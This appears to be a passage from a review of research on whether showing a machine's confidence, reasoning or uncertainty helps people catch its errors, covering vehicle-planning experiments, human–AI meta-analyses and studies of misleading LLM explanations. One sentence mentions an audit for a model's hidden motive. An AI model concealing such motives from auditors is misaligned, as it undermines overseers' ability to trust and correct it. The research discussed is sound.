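Seeing a machine's confidence helps people more when low confidence means the advice is probably wrong. In a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft using an aid that was right 89% of the time when it was confident and 25% of the time when it was not. A pilot who did the opposite of every unconfident recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, whereas the students would have been right only 40% of the time by doing the opposite of "somewhat confident" advice. Pilots who saw the confidence level followed wrong advice less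 often, though many rejected all unconfident advice, including the quarter that was correct.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports no benefit from confidence estimates in a task that involved predicting collisions. Alarms with several grades of warning have helped people more than on-off alarms, but in those experiments people were also doing a second task. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people with less time to check advice may depend more on a stated confidence level.

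### An experiment in which people caught more errors

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) used a similar task and got a better result. Participants directed several uncrewed vehicles, and a program recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. The program was wrong in three out of eight missions because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence.

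Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. First they saw only the plans. Next they also saw the program's reasoning about speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities. Finally they saw what the program was unsure of, in statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". The first two columns below come from rates in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, Bhaskara's 2017 review for Australia's defence department. The last column applies the formula for joint accuracy, with a = 5/8.

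| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The reasoning helped with both correct and wrong advice. The uncertainty statements helped almost entirely with wrong advice, whereas the Australian confidence labels had not helped overall. Participants did not take longer or report a higher workload at any level.

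One likely reason for the difference is that the statements were specific. People who read "somewhat confident" know to be careful, but they don't know what to check, as they would after reading a statement about fog. The programs also failed in different ways. The supporting information in Mercado and colleagues' displays was always accurate, so participants had to notice that the program's reasoning left out something they knew from another source, rather than find a false entry.

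People may also check more when they expect more errors. Mercado's program was right 62.5% of the time, and the Recommender 75%. In a 2023 experiment by Isabella Gegoff and colleagues, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe, transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the program was less reliable, but not when they knew it was more reliable. If this holds generally, a display will help people least in catching errors made by the most reliable machines.

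The 2016 results are imprecise. Each participant received wrong advice only three times at each level, so a single decision changed that person's rejection rate by 33 percentage points. The pages of results also lack a figure for people working alone. That figure matters because the program was so unreliable. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work suggesting that an aid less than about 70% to 75% reliable can leave people worse off than no aid. Participants who saw only the plans might have done better without them.

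In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who could set the level of transparency were no more accurate than people with a fixed setting. A designer might offer this choice because people seem to benefit from some kinds of information more than others.

### Results across many experiments

Taken together, experiments favour transparent displays. A review of 17 controlled experiments by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues found an overall trend towards better performance, without extra workload. The benefits were clearest when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. Robert Sargent, Brandon Walters and Christopher Wickens later carried out a meta-analysis, which combines the numerical results of many experiments. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that they found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for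 speed, and that people depended more on machines that were more transparent.

Depending more on the machine, which fits the Australian students' shift towards agreement, is good if the machine is usually right. But it also means that an average gain in accuracy can hide people's failure to catch the machine's errors. The next section covers a few experiments in which more information made people do worse.

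Evidence that displays improve situation awareness is weaker. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a simulated robot vehicle accompanying soldiers. One group saw the robot's current status, a second also saw which terrain would help or hinder it, and a third saw all of this plus the robot's projected status and uncertainty. The groups answered questions about the situation equally well. Bhaskara describes a 2016 experiment with a similar robot in which people who saw predicted outcomes scored better on questions about the robot's reasoning and future. This result is less convincing if they could read some of the answers from the screen. The advantage also disappeared when the display included uncertainty.

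A harder test is whether a person and an AI system together do better than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a result 2.3 points lower.

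| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when the person alone beat the AI system | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI system alone beat the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI systems helped people, but on average a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both, and more to how people and machines divide the work. Results were worst for tasks in which people chose among fixed options (−0.27). The average was higher for tasks in which people created something, such as a text or a picture (0.19), but it was based on only 34 results, so the true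 average could easily be zero or slightly negative.

### Why the better partner is hard to beat

In more than 95% of these experiments, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at the task than the system are also better at judging when to trust it. That would explain why people and AI systems together do well at identifying birds but badly at judging hotel reviews.

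Arithmetic makes the problem worse as the machine improves. When people accept or reject a machine's advice, the pair beats the machine only if the errors they correct outnumber the correct answers they reject:

(1 − a) × r > a × (1 − h)

Suppose people catch 60% of the machine's errors. If the machine is right 75% of the time, they correct 15 errors in 100 decisions, and the pair outperforms the machine alone as long as they accept more than 80% of its correct advice. If the machine is right 95% of the time, they correct only three errors and have to accept more than about 97% of its correct advice. At 99% accuracy, the threshold rises to about 99.4%. So a display for a very accurate machine has to help people catch its errors while rejecting almost none of its correct advice.

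AI systems have improved a lot since mid-2023, so the machine alone is better more often than it was then. But people may still be useful for catching a few very serious errors, which average accuracy counts the same as minor ones.

### People may need to learn what the display means

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful reading of the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They checked whether participants in the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues used had a chance to learn. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice, and participants never found out whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants got this feedback.

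Explanations seemed to help only when people received feedback.

| Results from conditions with explanations | Pair against the better of the two (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback (24 results) | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback (148 results) | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

An explanation alone can't show how often explanations like it accompany wrong answers. People have to learn this from experience, as the assembly-line workers in the previous section had to learn which objects the system misjudged. The Australian students received feedback after every mission, and with the high-transparency display, their joint result with the Recommender was better than the Recommender's own result or the students' own result in practice.

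The evidence is tentative. The interval for results with feedback includes zero, and none of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the papers with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, allowing for each of the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues considered, and the direction of the effect stayed the same.

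Feedback is also harder to provide outside a laboratory. An operator who rejects a recommended vehicle may never learn how it would have performed, and a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. Berger and colleagues point out that delayed or unreliable feedback hinders learning. A designer could address this by having people train on recorded cases with known outcomes before they use a display for real decisions.

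### Professionals and drivers

The students in these experiments had at most a few hours of experience and usually had no other task to do at the same time. Tatasciore and colleagues cite studies of experts in more realistic settings, including controlling nuclear power plants and navigating ships, and report that these studies also generally found better performance with transparency.

Studies with professionals are harder to interpret, though. In a realistic simulator, it is difficult to change only a system's transparency. Professionals also tend to supervise a machine and step in when necessary, instead of accepting or rejecting one proposal after another. In a control room, engineers can easily add a display of what a single automatic controller is doing. But making a whole system more transparent may change who does which job and how the team works together, and Tatasciore and colleagues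 warn that this can affect performance in unexpected ways.

Drivers also have little time to react. The students took about 11 seconds to make a correct decision, but in Tempe only 5.6 seconds passed between the first detection of the pedestrian and the crash. A driver can't study a car's reasoning in that time, so a display has to help by making the driver alert before anything goes wrong.

In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues tested a display of this kind with 59 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself through snow, and the display continuously showed one group how well the car could handle the conditions. On average, these drivers took control faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less than the other group did, as Chen and colleagues would expect from a display that reveals a machine's limits.

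That display showed how sure the car was of its own ability, not what it had detected. Pictures of detected cars and pedestrians, like those on Tesla's and Waymo's screens, help differently because the driver has to compare them with the road. Raïssa Pokam and colleagues came closer to testing this kind of display in a 2019 experiment, in which people supervised an automated car using augmented reality. Tatasciore and colleagues count it among the studies that favour transparency. The Tempe crash suggested that such a display would help most by showing what a driver can't see through the windscreen, such as the path the car predicts for a pedestrian.

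### Displays that read a neural network

In the vehicle experiments, researchers decided what the Recommender would recommend and what the display would show. When the Recommender overlooked rain, the rain symbol was always missing, so the display accurately showed what the Recommender had taken into account, even when it was wrong about the weather. A display that relies on a probe or a verbalizer can be wrong about the network itself, because these methods can misread it.

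Some studies described earlier showed people decoded information but did not measure how well people and machines performed together. TalkTuner's users gave their opinions of the panel, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts solved their puzzles without a machine. In Anthropic's search for a hidden motive, the auditor that read the descriptions was a language model rather than a person.

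Suppose the Recommender were a neural network, and a probe reported with 90% accuracy whether it had taken the rain into account. If the network fails to account for rain in 25 missions out of 100, the probe will give, on average, 22.5 correct warnings and 7.5 false ones from the other 75 missions. Three-quarters of its warnings are then correct, so operators have good reason to check them. If the network improves and fails to account for rain in only five missions, the same probe will give 4.5 correct warnings and 9.5 false ones. About two-thirds of its warnings are then false, and operators may learn to ignore them.

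Researchers could test whether people can use such a display by repeating the vehicle experiment with a trained network and three versions of the screen. One would show only the recommendation, one would show the probe's readings, and one would show what the network had actually taken into account, which the researchers could establish by intervention. The difference in performance between the last two would measure how much misreadings hurt. The missions should include unfamiliar conditions, because probes that work well on familiar cases can fail on new ones, and operators are most likely to need the display in those conditions.

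## When does seeing more of the machine's view make people do worse?

Even an accurate display can lead people to worse decisions. In some experiments, people who saw more of a machine's reasoning followed more of its wrong advice. In others, they missed mistakes that people with a plainer display noticed. Researchers have found several causes, and the remedy depends on the cause.

### Reasons make people agree

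The Australian students in the previous section were more inclined to accept the Recommender's advice when they saw its reasoning. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes the same shift in two earlier experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, published in 2023 and 2024. People became better at telling good advice from bad, but mainly because they accepted more of the good advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, however, people given more transparency rejected less of the bad advice and became worse at telling it from the good.

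If a machine is right 75% of the time, people who accept 5 percentage points more of its advice become 2.5 points more accurate, even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that explanations of text can have a similar effect. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose items on which the AI system was about as accurate as a person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Some participants saw the system's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation for a review highlighted the words that counted most towards the answer, and the explanation for a logic question was a short argument written by a person.

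On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the system's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, they made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Replacing the system's highlights with ones a person had chosen made no significant difference, so poor explanations were probably not the main problem.

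On the book reviews, however, explanations improved people's decisions by 5% when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the system's mistakes on these reviews and may have learned to rely on it less. Participants were told after each decision whether they had been right. In Berger and colleagues' analysis, explanations looked more useful when people got this kind of feedback. The person and the system together outperformed either alone, but they also did so without explanations.

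### One detail too many

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether seeing a machine's reasons prevents complacency, which means accepting the machine's advice without checking it against the available information. Sixty people each supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles on three missions while also watching camera feeds for threats. A program called RoboLeader recommended six route changes per mission, two of them wrong. Messages from a commander reported whether a danger on the current route was real or had passed, so participants could catch every mistake without knowing RoboLeader's reasons.

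One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw the reason for each one, such as a possible bomb on the road, and a third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report.

| What the screen showed | Wrong advice accepted (out of 6) | Right decisions (out of 18) | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 3.25 | 14.1 | 58.6 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 15.7 | 54.4 |
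| Recommendation, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 14.7 | 61.6 |

People accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong recommendations from RoboLeader when they were shown the reason, but adding the age of the report undid most of that gain. Right decisions also fell, from 15.7 to 14.7, but that difference was too small to be reliable with 20 people in each group. The group that caught the most errors also trusted RoboLeader least.

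Wright and colleagues had expected too much information to overwhelm people, but the third group's answers don't fit that explanation well. These participants reported no higher workload than the second group and less time pressure (46 compared with 62). They also scored better on questions about their surroundings, which suggests they were paying attention to other tasks at the expense of the route. Wright and colleagues think the age of the report was ambiguous, since a six-hour-old report might or might not still be true, and that people who didn't know what to make of it deferred to RoboLeader. Marking old reports as "probably out of date" would help test this, because the display would be just as long but less ambiguous.

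In a second experiment with 60 new participants, the map also showed hazards on the suggested route, and RoboLeader's reasons covered both routes. The three groups accepted an average of 1.00, 0.90 and 1.50 wrong recommendations, but these differences were not reliable. Even people who saw no reasons accepted far fewer wrong recommendations than the equivalent group in the first experiment. But they made only 13.2 right decisions out of 18, so they must have rejected nearly four good recommendations each, compared with about one before. They also took about 11 seconds per decision, up from less than 8. The extra information seems to have made them more sceptical of all advice rather than better at judging it.

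### A flat with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with a model simple enough to show in full. In the first experiment, 1,250 people, most of them with the model's help, estimated the selling prices of flats in New York. The simpler version of the model added $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom to a fixed amount, while the longer version used eight features. Some people saw the model's weights, and others saw only the resulting price. The two versions gave the same rounded prices for nearly all the flats, so any difference in people's estimates had to come mainly from how the model was presented.

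Two odd flats followed ten ordinary ones. The stranger one, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Its bathrooms added 3 × $350,000 = $1,050,000 to the model's price estimate, more than the $726,000 from its floor area. Anyone who could see the weights had enough information to spot the problem.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. But on the ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the price from the eight-feature model, although following it would have improved their estimates. On the three-bathroom flat, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. On the other odd flat, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made the best estimates, and people who saw the weights made the worst. A second experiment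 with 750 people and prices closer to the US average had similar results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two causes. One was overload, since people busy with the weights might not notice the bathrooms. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. Participants had to guess the model's price before giving their own. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its inflated price well, so they had a high number in mind when they made their own estimate.

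A later experiment with 800 people left out the guess. Those who saw the weights still did worse, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and among them, seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. This fits the overload explanation, since people could correct the price once they noticed what was odd about the flat. The message may also have worked as a hint that the price was wrong.

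The participants were not property experts, and the study covered only one kind of model. The researchers still used the model's visible weights to work out which flats it would get wrong. As with the logs from the Tempe crash, people could find the faults when they had time to study the model, but not when they were making a quick decision.

### Feeling that one understands

People often think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) applies the idea to AI. It cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a system after reading its explanations but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

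Language models can easily make people feel that they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated their understanding and trust higher when a language model's text accompanied diagrams of an AI system's decisions. Such ratings could rise even if people learned nothing, so a study of understanding also needs questions with right answers.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) measured how later steps depended on earlier ones in the reasoning that language models write before they answer. They then asked people to identify which earlier steps had influenced later ones. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Readers often formed the same story about how the model had reasoned, but even on questions where they largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

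Readers also miss plain errors in a model's written reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture, a description of a moral situation and a model's reasoning about whether the conduct was acceptable. The researchers had inserted an error into most of the pieces of reasoning.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
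|---|---|---|---|
| No inserted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, and Park and colleagues found that they were also the most common errors in the reasoning of six real models. The vehicle experiments posed a similar difficulty, since the only sign that a Recommender had overlooked rain was a missing symbol. A confident tone lowered the odds that readers would report an error, multiplying them by about 0.61. If half of the readers would otherwise have reported an error, 38% would do so with the confident tone. The tone had no clear effect on agreement or trust.

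The researchers in this study asked participants about errors, so everyone knew to look for them. People reading for other purposes would probably notice fewer. Everyone also saw the reasoning, so the results can't show whether hiding it would have been better.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people AI answers to science and maths problems from a very difficult entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants could not solve the problems themselves. Each group of 25 saw something different alongside the answers.

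| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the reasoning and the one-sided arguments persuaded people whether or not the answer was right. Their figures only partly support this. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so their judgements were more accurate. Those who saw one-sided arguments accepted more right answers and slightly more wrong ones. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the standard error of a difference is about 7 points (√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.07). Even the apparent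 benefit of two-sided arguments for catching wrong answers could therefore be chance.

The helpfulness ratings are better evidence of false understanding. People rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written them after the answers existed. The figure for the answering model's own reasoning was 56.5%. A verbalizer's fluent but false description of an activation could appeal to readers in the same way.

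### Showing something people can check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations rarely help because they rarely let people verify the answer. If a robot vacuum cleaner reports that the hall door is shut, its owner can look at the door. A paragraph about how the robot compares routes might be more informative, but the owner can't check it by looking.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers. Some answers came with an explanation, some with clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation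 contradicted itself, but only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so.

A source helps only if people open it and it contains the relevant evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an experiment in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that linked each claim in a language model's answer to evidence from research papers. They trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. The time needed to check a source ranges from a glance at a door to reading a paper.

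### Asking for the person's judgement first

Designers can also make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking them to give their own answer first. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that such measures may reduce overreliance but require more effort.

In another of the experiments with flats, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned anything about the model. They then saw its prices and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. However, everyone here estimated first, so the evidence that this helps comes from a comparison with the earlier experiments, which also differed in other ways.

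Asking for a first estimate also shows how far advice changes someone's mind. If u₁ is the first estimate, m the model's price and u₂ the final estimate, then

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Someone who moves from $900,000 to $1,100,000 after seeing a model's price of $1,300,000 has moved halfway toward it, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to advice from the two-feature model with visible feature weights as to advice from the eight-feature model with hidden ones. The tendency to agree with visible reasoning therefore doesn't appear in every task.

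This remedy takes at least as much time as doing the task alone. In Bansal and colleagues' study, people working alone took about 17 seconds for a review and a minute for a logic question. A driver facing a hazard like the one in Tempe would have no time for it.

### Showing detail only when something is unusual

A display could save time by showing more only when the machine is unsure. In each set of 50 reviews, Bansal and colleagues' system misjudged eight, seven of them among the 25 on which it was least confident. Someone who judged only those 25 from scratch could catch nearly all the errors in about 7 minutes, instead of the 14 needed for all 50.

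The researchers built a display on this principle. It highlighted evidence for both possible answers when the system's confidence was low, and only for the system's answer otherwise. People disagreed with the system more often when its confidence was low, but they were not significantly more accurate than with only its answer and confidence. The plainer display was a strong baseline because it already warned people when confidence was low. People can also doubt an answer without knowing which one is right.

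The red message about bathrooms had a clearer benefit and took only a moment to read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared displays with and without the message, both for people who saw the weights and for people who did not. But they tested the message only on flats that the model overpriced. An automatic detector of unusual inputs would also flag flats that the model priced correctly, and people might then make those prices less accurate.

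### Practising on the machine's mistakes

Training people on a machine's failures takes time beforehand but adds none to the decision itself. The evidence that it helps is mostly indirect. The people who judged book reviews seem to have benefited from seeing obvious mistakes, and the assembly-line workers described earlier did better when a simple rule predicted the system's errors.

Practice on ordinary cases may not prepare people for a model's mistakes on unusual ones. Before the first test with flats, participants practised on ten others and learned the true price of each. All ten were ordinary, so participants had no experience of the model's fault with bathrooms. A direct test would give one group practice with odd flats and another the same amount of practice with ordinary ones, then compare their estimates for new flats of both kinds.

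The test would need both kinds because seeing failures can also make people reject good advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed the odd flats last in their first experiment because earlier research had found that people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. A trainee who learns that the model overprices extra bathrooms can correct those prices and keep the rest, but one who learns only that it makes mistakes may start changing prices that were right.
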